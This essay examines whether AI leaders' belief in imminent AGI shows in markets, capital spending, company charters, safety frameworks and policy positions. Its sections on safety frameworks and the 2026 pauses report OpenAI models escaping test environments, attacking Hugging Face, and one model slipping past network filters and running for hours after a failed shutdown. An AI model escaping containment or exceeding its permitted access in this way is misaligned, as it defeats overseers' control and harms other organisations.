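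Open and closed models use similar technology, and forecasters adjusted their AGI dates in much the same way after releases of both kinds. Investors may have reacted to who would profit, since open models spread the gains more widely, or companies may have to borrow to run open models on their own computers. The releases may also have coincided with other news. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought AGI forecasts forward and those that pushed them back, although that difference is one of Andrews and Farboodi's strongest results. With so few releases, a different choice of models can evidently change the conclusion.

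Even a solid result would apply only to bond investors as a whole. The Treasury market is worth about $32 trillion, so a few dozen technology billionaires could all expect the Singularity by 2030 without much affecting its prices.

### What companies spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most people who make forecasts in essays and podcasts risk nothing by doing so, but spending this much could ruin a company if the demand did not come.

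In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to work out what such spending implies about growth. They add Oracle to the four companies and estimate the combined spending of all five in 2027.

| Year | Capital spending by the five companies | Equivalent share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
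| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The shares are approximate, because the companies also build outside the United States and spend some of the money on things like warehouses.

Wachter and Wachter assume that managers keep investing until the last dollar just breaks even. On that assumption, they estimate that the AI sector would have to become about 2.7 times as productive to justify the spending. This gain alone would add about 5 percentage points to the American economy's total growth by 2030. That is roughly one extra point a year, which would be an impressive boom but far short of a Singularity.

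They get more dramatic results by adding a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. The extra growth by 2030 then ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, and they call the most extreme scenario "singularity". They chose the 50 per cent to represent maximum uncertainty and to cover the range of industry forecasts, rather than deriving it from the spending data, so their larger estimates partly reflect what executives were already saying.

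Their model also weakens the argument from low interest rates. They expect long-term growth of about 7 per cent a year, but that growth is so uncertain that people save as a precaution, and the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point. If that is right, investors could expect very rapid growth while real rates stayed close to their current level.

Capital spending is poor evidence of what any particular executive believes, because a supplier can profit from other people's beliefs. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on computing capacity that it has committed to OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon needs to believe only that these customers will pay, not that they will build a superintelligence. When investment in telecommunications reached about 1.5 per cent of GDP in the late 1990s, investors were mostly hoping for ordinary profits from internet traffic.

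Regulatory filings are more reliable than speeches because investors can sue a company that misleads them. By March 2026 Microsoft had disclosed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $92.7 billion nine months earlier, and some of these commitments run for many years. But when Wachter and Wachter wrote, none of the five companies had given formal guidance in a filing even for 2027. Amodei, meanwhile, was writing about industry spending in the "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029".

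A filing can also make a belief look stronger than it is. OpenAI's 2018 warning to investors that money might lose its role after AGI would have helped protect the company if investors had later complained about losing their money. A lawyer who did not take AGI seriously might still have recommended including the warning.

### What a stake shows about its owner

Venture capitalists can expect to profit from bets that will probably fail, so their investments are weak evidence that they expect AGI. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into an AI company and thinks it has a 3 per cent chance of building AGI and returning a hundred times her money, and a 97 per cent chance of losing it all. The expected value of her stake is 0.03 × $100 billion = $3 billion, three times what she paid.

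The share of her fortune that she invests is better evidence of how likely she thinks success is than the amount. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, gives the share that makes a fortune grow fastest over many bets. For this bet it is about 2 per cent, so $1 billion would be a sensible stake for someone with $50 billion. To justify risking half her fortune for the same payoff, she would need to think success about 50 per cent likely. The share is a better guide to the beliefs of outside investors than to those of founders, who often have most of their wealth in one company because they started it. An investor might also expect a large return from useful software without thinking about AGI.

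The strongest believers might invest less than other people. If Musk expects money not to matter in 2036, he has little reason to buy an asset that will pay off in 2040. If the interest-rate argument is right, he should borrow as much as he can for as long as he can and spend the money now. But heavy borrowing is not a good test of belief, because rich people already borrow against their shares to avoid selling them and paying tax.

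Some of the elite have prepared for disaster. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and a large piece of land in Big Sur that he could fly to. He mentioned an attack by AI as one of the dangers his friends talked about, along with a synthetic virus and nuclear war. The same supplies would be useful in several of these disasters, so they do not show how likely he thought any one of them was. They also cost him little relative to his wealth. A man with $1 billion who spends $5 million on a shelter has used half a per cent of his fortune, and he might reasonably do that for a danger he thinks will probably never come. A shelter would be little protection against a superintelligence trying to kill him, so a man who buys one may be more afraid of other people.

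## Company records: whether the belief changes how AI is built

Bucar says that technology leaders' beliefs are shaping how they develop AI. If so, their companies should have done some things that an ordinary company in the same position would not have. The decisions that shape an AI company can cost far more than a private shelter, and its charters, contracts and incident reports record many of them.

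Ordinary AI companies are hard to find, since Google owns DeepMind and Meta now employs Wang. The best comparisons are Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as it was a few years ago, along with companies in other industries that had to decide how to handle a dangerous product.

### OpenAI's charter and profit cap

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unusually for a business, it also promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's stated reason was that a race in the final stages might leave no time for safety precautions.

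In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. This required no sacrifice when OpenAI was a non-profit trying to recruit idealistic researchers, but by late 2026 it should have required a large one. Given how soon Altman and Amodei both expect powerful AI, Anthropic looks like the kind of rival OpenAI had in mind, yet the two companies still compete. They came closest to joining forces in November 2023, when the directors who had just fired Altman approached Amodei about a merger. Amodei declined, and Altman returned to OpenAI within days.

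In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise capital, but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, or $1 billion on $10 million, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it would create far more wealth than it owed its investors. The cap was also commercially useful because it let a charity raise private money without seeming to abandon its mission.

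Investors who expected an ordinary success gave up nothing by agreeing to the cap, since even a return of 20 times their investment would be far below it. The cap would cost them money only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. The founders must have taken that possibility seriously enough to provide for it in the terms, but investors could sign without believing it would happen.

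OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when investors valued the company at $500 billion and the limit no longer looked remote. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit kept control and about a quarter of the shares. Altman had argued that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when many were building it. SoftBank had also made part of its investment conditional on the restructuring. Believers who expect enormous returns, such as SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, have the most reason to object to a cap on them. His belief may have helped to remove a rule that other believers had written.

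Altman still defends the non-profit's control of OpenAI. He says the company put up with an "incredibly complicated structure" so that it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once included a similar limit. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology until OpenAI's board decided that the company had built AGI, and had no rights to the AGI itself. OpenAI wanted to keep AGI out of the commercial control of any one company. Technology licences normally end on a date, and OpenAI would not have tied one to AGI unless it thought AGI might arrive. Microsoft need not have shared that belief, because if it considered AGI remote, it could accept the clause without expecting to lose anything. The clause also gave OpenAI leverage in later negotiations.

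Microsoft and OpenAI gave up the AGI clause in stages. In October 2025 they agreed that Microsoft would keep its rights until 2032 even if an independent panel declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Daily AI Bites' *Why OpenAI Just Killed the AGI Clause* (2026). In April 2026 they dropped the clause. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI may sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft royalties until 2030.

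OpenAI (2026) said the new agreement was meant to provide flexibility and certainty and to spread the benefits of AI widely. Daily AI Bites points to commercial motives. OpenAI was pursuing a $50 billion partnership with Amazon and preparing for a possible stock market listing, and uncertainty over who would decide when AGI had arrived was a liability for both.

OpenAI gave up its right to withhold AGI from Microsoft, although its leaders' forecasts implied that it would need that right within a few years. When its business interests conflicted with its belief about AGI, it put the business first. Perhaps access to other cloud providers was worth more to OpenAI than the right, or its lawyers doubted that a court would enforce a clause that depended on such a vague event.

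### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. It also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The stated purpose is to let the board put the public interest ahead of profit if AI becomes dangerous enough that the two conflict.

Being a public benefit corporation is weak evidence of belief, since the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and the online education company Coursera are public benefit corporations too. Musk founded xAI as one in 2023 but gave up the status the next year, so a founder can fear AI intensely without keeping that legal form. Anthropic's trust is more unusual because the founders gave power to outsiders who might overrule them. Founders who want protection from shareholders normally give themselves extra votes, as Zuckerberg did at Meta and Page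 did at Google.

The trust may also help the company recruit cautious researchers and reassure customers. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust would be much better evidence that the belief changes how AI is built if the directors it elected had stopped a profitable product against management's wishes.

### Building general systems by scaling

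The leading AI companies chose to train ever larger general models instead of building a separate system for each task, and the scaling laws are the usual justification. Amodei wrote in June that AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier and were now doing most of the programming at the leading companies. But a general model also makes commercial sense, because a company can train it once and sell it to programmers, lawyers and hospitals.

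Companies with no declared interest in AGI were already building larger language models too. In February 2020 Microsoft announced what was then the largest published language model, with 17 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed a few months later with 175 billion. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia reached 530 billion in October 2021, and Google reached 540 billion in April 2022, all before ChatGPT showed how many people would use such a model.

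The comparison is imperfect, because Microsoft was already OpenAI's main investor and Google owned DeepMind. But it suggests the belief affected the timing more than the direction. OpenAI's leaders were willing to make a tenfold jump before anyone had found a large market for the result, and other companies might have taken a year or two longer to do the same.

### Is AGI a bad goal for research?

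Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that making AGI the goal distorts research in six ways. Researchers assume that they share an aim because they use the same word, although they mean different things by it. Vague aims lead to bad experiments, because nobody can say which result would count as failure. Definitions that look technical hide political and ethical choices about which abilities are worth having. Fashion, funding and luck can make a goal more popular than its merits justify. Calling a system "general" lets its builders put off deciding what it is for. And the people and disciplines that the field already excludes have even less say in what it tries to build.

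One of their examples is OpenAI's definition of AGI, which defines success by economic value. Another is the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which earns researchers money and prestige even when the benchmarks are poor measures of performance in real use. They recommend that the field pursue several specific goals and let a wider range of people choose them.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft supports the point that AGI is a vague term. The two companies did business for years on terms that depended on AGI, and they had to use a profit target to define it.

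The main reply is that general systems work. For example, Alpoge used Claude, a general system, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which would be very surprising if the pursuit of AGI were producing mostly hype and bad science. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also mention that most of the field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades. They use this history to show that researchers should keep many approaches alive. But a supporter of AGI could use it to defend a minority that backed large neural networks when most experts expected little from them.

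The results do not answer the objection about who chooses the goals, and the money might have achieved more elsewhere. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had one narrow purpose and earned its makers a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Nobody knows what fifty such projects would have produced with the same budget, although a company trying to build AGI produced this one.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize the goal of AGI, which companies can pursue without believing in the Singularity. If incentives and luck explain why researchers pursue AGI, some of the distortion these critics describe would remain even if nobody expected a Singularity.

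### Automating AI research

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Of all the companies' decisions, this one is most closely connected to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

Companies also have a reason to automate AI research even if they don't expect a Singularity. It saves money, because researchers are among the most expensive employees in the world. In 2017, Google began using machine learning to design neural networks. By early 2018 it was selling the method to businesses as Cloud AutoML, which let customers build image classifiers without hiring experts.

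The companies talk about success differently from ordinary businesses. A manufacturer that had found a way to automate its laboratories would boast about it to investors. Kahn's *Fortune* article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was describing growing dangers and hoping the industry would slow down, even as the company explained how AI was speeding up its research. OpenAI later cited his view that the possibility of recursive self-improvement calls for "extreme caution". The belief therefore seems to explain why the companies issue warnings better than it explains the work they do.

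### Safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that set capability thresholds, such as the ability to seriously help someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a threshold, the company had to have stronger safeguards, and it promised to stop training if it could not provide them. TIME describes Anthropic as the first laboratory to commit to safety measures in proportion to a new model's risks before training it, and says OpenAI and DeepMind later adopted similar policies.

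Amodei told the magazine that Anthropic had "tried to make commitment to safety a positive" for the company, so the policy was partly a selling point. Legal pressure explains many of the later frameworks. Amazon and Meta published theirs in early 2025, as they had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models regulated under the European Union's AI Act, while its older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had no such obligation in 2023, and its leaders' beliefs are the most natural explanation for why it moved first.

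The commitments weakened as competition grew. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping would help nobody while competitors continued. A sincere believer in the singularity could agree with him, but the new policy also suited a company that wanted to keep up with its competitors.

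Companies also decide for themselves when a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped onto the internet during an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, "High" risk for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to "say much more" about how the threshold worked.

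### The pauses of August and September 2026

In August OpenAI slowed its model development. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller ones to test its safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical level.

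OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays". It estimated that monitoring a model added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first said, a few days before OpenAI's announcement, that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. By early September it had paused some training too. Fortune (2026) noted that both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings and seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously.

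A company can pause after an accident without believing in a Singularity. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, far longer than either of OpenAI's pauses. Both companies had to worry about lawsuits, regulators and their reputations. But Uber was reacting to a death, while the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody. OpenAI seems to have paused more because it feared what a stronger model might do than because of the damage already done.

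A shortage of computing power is another possible motive, since pausing training can free computers to serve customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in the week Altman discussed a joint pause with rival companies, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra had strained its capacity. But a company motivated mainly by a shortage of computers would be unlikely to choose safeguards that use so many more of them.

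OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how a research model meant to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and asked an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI decided to restart the model's training from scratch.

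On 28 September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) points out in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The delay is weaker evidence of belief than the pauses in training. Any software company might hold back a product that sometimes does things its users have not authorised, but most would not stop research that no customer could see.

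Even the pauses in training had an ordinary legal motive by then, because the escaped models had broken into other organisations' systems. In November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 escapes from its test environments. Belief in the singularity and fear of liability both seem to have influenced OpenAI's behaviour in September, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

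### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei published his September essay between OpenAI's two pauses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had done little damage, but his argument depended on a forecast that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet. He wrote that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria.

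Amodei asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of progress, and governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes his support for one less costly and therefore weaker evidence of belief. An agreement among companies to slow down also somewhat resembles a cartel, and TechSpot reports that the proposal helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

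Altman and Musk quickly said that they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, but agreeing required no sacrifice. Altman also told *Fortune* that week that, with so much happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Safety may have strengthened the case for waiting, but OpenAI was already considering a delay for financial reasons. Ma notes that *The New York Times* had reported in June, before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027 to go public. A major reason was that shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, had performed poorly after an initial jump.

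Employees who shared the belief were often unhappy with what it led their companies to do. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (Choe, 2026) quotes Joe Benton, who resigned from an Anthropic safety team the day before the essay appeared. Benton wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence", because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. If he is right, the belief has probably sped up AI development and occasionally slowed it.

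Both companies followed up in the autumn. OpenAI proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star". OpenAI now trains models without live internet access and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and introduced its short delay before using new models in research, then went public in November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei still asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

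### A decision made before anyone was watching

In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also described how such choices can benefit the company. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in the practice too. If responsible practices attract the best researchers, outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic adopted them for its mission or for commercial advantage.

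In the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had a working version of Claude but kept it private to do more safety testing and avoid starting a race. This decision is harder to explain as publicity. Few people outside the industry had heard of Anthropic, so it had little praise to gain, and OpenAI won the market that Anthropic might have opened.

Even so, Anthropic's leaders may not have known how much they were giving up by holding back its chatbot, since ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI's staff. Google, a large company protecting its search business, made much the same choice as Anthropic, a small company worried about superintelligence. Google held back its own capable chatbot, LaMDA, partly because it feared for its reputation.

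## Do people who expect a transformation want different policies?

A company's decisions are hard to trace to a belief because they reflect the motives of its founders, investors and lawyers. Individuals' policy preferences should be easier to trace. If expecting a transformation changes what people want from government, people who disagree about AI's future but are otherwise alike should support different laws.

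### Timing, outcome and policy

The grid below sorts people by when they expect superhuman AI and whether they are mostly hopeful or worried about it, and lists policies they have supported.

| | Mostly hopeful | Mostly worried |
|---|---|---|
| Expects superhuman AI soon | Greg Brockman: one federal law in place of state rules. Sam Altman in June 2026: no government approval before a model's release | Dario Amodei: binding rules for leading companies and a coordinated slowdown. Alexandr Wang: restraint on AI that improves itself |
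| Expects slower or more ordinary change | Marc Andreessen: one federal law in place of state rules | Hardly any technology leaders. Academic critics such as Timnit Gebru: disclosure rules for existing systems |

Brockman and Amodei both expect superhuman AI soon, but they funded opposite sides in the 2026 midterm elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants a single federal AI law to override state laws. Its backers argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says they aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Anthropic gave $40 million to a rival network, Public First, which wants binding rules for the leading AI companies, and Amodei also donated to its committees.

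Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the network that Brockman supports. Yet if Brennan is right, Andreessen expects AI to change the world only as much as the internet did. People with either forecast can favor the same law, because those who think AI is an ordinary technology see no need for special rules, while those who expect it to bring abundance within a few years don't want to delay it.

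Beliefs about the outcome match these policies better than beliefs about timing do, but the match is partly misleading. Amodei describes the dangers of AI in the same essays where he asks for rules, so his belief about the outcome and his policy are not independent evidence. Financial interests match the policies just as well. State rules might burden many start-ups that Andreessen and Horowitz invest in, and Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic.

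People can also share both beliefs and still want different policies. Yudkowsky and Amodei both fear that superintelligence could end badly, but Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Amodei thinks a halt is infeasible. On this question, they differ mainly over whether superintelligence is inevitable.

Few technology leaders both doubt that AGI is near and worry about AI, perhaps because people with those views have little reason to start an AI company. Holding both views is more common among academics. When other researchers called for a pause in 2023, Gebru and her co-authors instead asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data.

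Altman expected superhuman AI soon throughout 2026, but the policies he supported changed during the year. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early June he urged Congress to fund testing by the Commerce Department rather than require government approval before companies release new models. Within days, he and Pachocki published a plan for OpenAI, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which compared AI to electricity reaching rural American towns in the 1920s. The plan also called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

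On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on superintelligence and suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that did not.

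Altman had become less cheerful in public over the same months, which fits the idea that people's beliefs about how AI will turn out influence the policies they support. But the Hugging Face attack, the threat of lawsuits and his rivals' proposals could each have changed his position without changing his beliefs.

His positions are also easier to reconcile than they look. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* contrasts a view of AI as a "normal technology", like the printing press, with one in which superintelligence arrives. For AI at about today's level, the company wants minimal extra regulation and no "50-state patchwork". Someone who agrees can oppose a licence for every new model and still want strict limits on superintelligence. Their answer to a poll question about regulating AI would depend on which kind of AI they had in mind.

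### What technology founders want from government

Founders may also dislike AI rules because they dislike regulation in general. In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). They contacted a random sample of 4,245, received 691 responses and analysed the 603 from US citizens and residents. Most of these respondents were millionaires, though few can have been billionaires. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,152 donors to the two main parties and 1,636 members of the public.

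The founders were mostly Democrats. About 75 per cent had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9 per cent Donald Trump. Most favoured same-sex marriage (96 per cent), higher taxes on incomes above $1 million (83 per cent) and universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes (82 per cent). But 82 per cent thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted labour unions to have less influence, a view held by 18 per cent of Democratic donors.

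Broockman and colleagues also asked everyone to choose between four combinations of policies.

| Preferred combination | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation, tax the wealthy for social programmes | 60% | 35% | 21% | 30% |
| Tight regulation, tax the wealthy for social programmes | 18% | 63% | 3% | 32% |
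| Light regulation, no such taxes | 19% | 2% | 75% | 29% |
| Tight regulation, no such taxes | 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% |

Libertarians would have chosen light regulation without the taxes, so the usual picture of Silicon Valley as libertarian does not fit these founders.

The obvious explanation is self-interest, since regulation costs founders money. To test this, Broockman and colleagues asked half the founders whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and 93 per cent said yes. They asked the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday, and 96 per cent said yes, although software founders don't profit from higher flower prices. Among the general public, 61 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans thought the florists' price increase was unfair.

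In a second experiment, people rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 4, that government regulation of business does more harm than good. When the question named the technology industry instead of business, the founders' agreement rose by about 0.3 points and Democratic donors' by almost 0.5, so the founders did not seem especially protective of their own industry. Their dislike of regulation had limits, since their agreement fell by half a point when the question named the financial industry.

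Broockman and colleagues think the industry attracts people who already trust markets and entrepreneurs. They surveyed Stanford students in March 2018 and found that 57 per cent of computer science majors chose light regulation with redistribution, almost the same share as among founders, compared with 39 per cent of biology majors. This suggests that founders often hold this outlook before they start a company. On unions, however, the computer science students resembled other Democrats, so founders may acquire their views on unions once they employ people.

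The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove causation. A computer science student may already be thinking of the company he hopes to start, and a few years at Stanford may have taught him how people in Silicon Valley talk about regulation.

The survey did not cover AGI, but its results suggest another explanation for founders' views on AI policy. In 2017, 70 per cent of the founders opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. If the same attitude to regulation shapes their views on AI, their opinions on regulating Uber may predict their opinions on an AI law better than the year they expect AGI does. That would help explain why Brockman and Andreessen fund the same campaign despite their different forecasts. There appears to be no published test of this prediction.

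Dislike of regulation does not explain well why Altman changed his position in 2026, because a lasting attitude cannot by itself explain a change of mind. The survey is also nearly ten years old, and some prominent industry figures, including Musk and Andreessen, have since backed Trump.

Gregory Ferenstein, one of the three researchers, suggests in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics* that the founders' views on taxes, trade and unions share a deeper cause, "a radical optimism in the future". He notes that 80 per cent of them would put economic growth ahead of policies that ensured equality but slowed growth. Google and Facebook are donors to Brookings, though Ferenstein says no donation influenced his conclusions. If he is right, founders' hopes for AI and their dislike of regulation may have the same source, and it would make little sense to ask which of the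 two determines the policies they favour.

### Officials who expect AGI soon

National security officials usually have less money at stake in AI than founders do. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American specialists for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between April and July 2026. About 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government. The researchers defined AGI as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The respondents' median best guess for its arrival was 2032, and 80 per cent expected it by 2035.

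Despite these similar dates, they disagreed about how to weigh the speed of AI development against safety. About 38 per cent wanted a balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent leaned towards speed. Only about a fifth expected AGI after 2035, so even if all of that fifth leaned towards speed, roughly 9 per cent of the sample must have expected AGI by 2035 and leaned towards speed. By the same arithmetic, at least 12 per cent must have expected it by 2035 and leaned towards safety.

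People's beliefs about how AI would turn out did not determine their policy views either. Fifty-six people estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and also gave the highest chance they thought society should accept. For 61 per cent of them, the estimate was at or above that limit. Yet fewer than a third of all respondents leaned towards safety. Some may have thought America would be in more danger if it slowed down alone.

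The specialists agreed more about specific measures. Ninety-six per cent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. People can support both without expecting AGI. One respondent wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy".

The sample is not representative. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and the researchers warn that people who already consider AI important may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues aimed only to describe the answers, not to test whether one belief leads to another.

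An older pair of surveys separates party from expectations more clearly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in spring 2023, after it did. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI, but Democrats wanted more regulation.

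Support for regulating AI nevertheless rose in both parties, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. Over the same year, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. Growing pessimism may have increased support for regulation, but Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other explanations. The totals also don't show whether the officials who became more pessimistic were the ones who changed their minds about regulation.

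### Members of Congress

In January 2026 an independent researcher used two language models to assess every member of Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove their views.

The researcher listed 21 members of Congress who seemed to take AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Party made no clear difference to whether members took AGI seriously, but it made more difference to what they feared. Those most worried about existential risk were mainly Democrats, while the five who worried only about losing a race with China were all Republicans.

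Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, was working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, described AGI as a possible finish line in the race with China. Bruce Westerman, also a Republican, thought humanity might have been better off without discovering AI, but said "the cat's out of the bag" and that a race was under way. A pessimist who thinks AI is inevitable may therefore want their country to build it faster.

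These scores are only a rough guide. Claude found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, who may hold strong views they have not expressed in public. Politicians' statements also reflect what their staff write and what their voters want to hear. The researcher checked some scores and quotations, found at least one small error, and described the scores as noisy.

Some of the classifications look doubtful. The researcher put Eric Burlison on the list after he said that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which someone could believe without expecting AGI. The researcher counted Elissa Slotkin as mostly concerned about China rather than safety, but two months later she introduced a bill to restrict the military's use of AI in lethal force, domestic surveillance and nuclear weapons. Even accurate scores would only describe what members say about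 AI, not how they would vote.

### Separating belief from party and money

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether changing people's expectations about AI would also change their policy views. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that AI would cause widespread job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

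This could mean that timing beliefs have little effect on policy views, or that the experiment did not change those beliefs enough to tell. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) notes that the forecasts barely changed participants' own estimates of when job losses would come. Only the group given a forecast of 2060 became significantly more worried about losing their jobs, perhaps because they found that date more credible.

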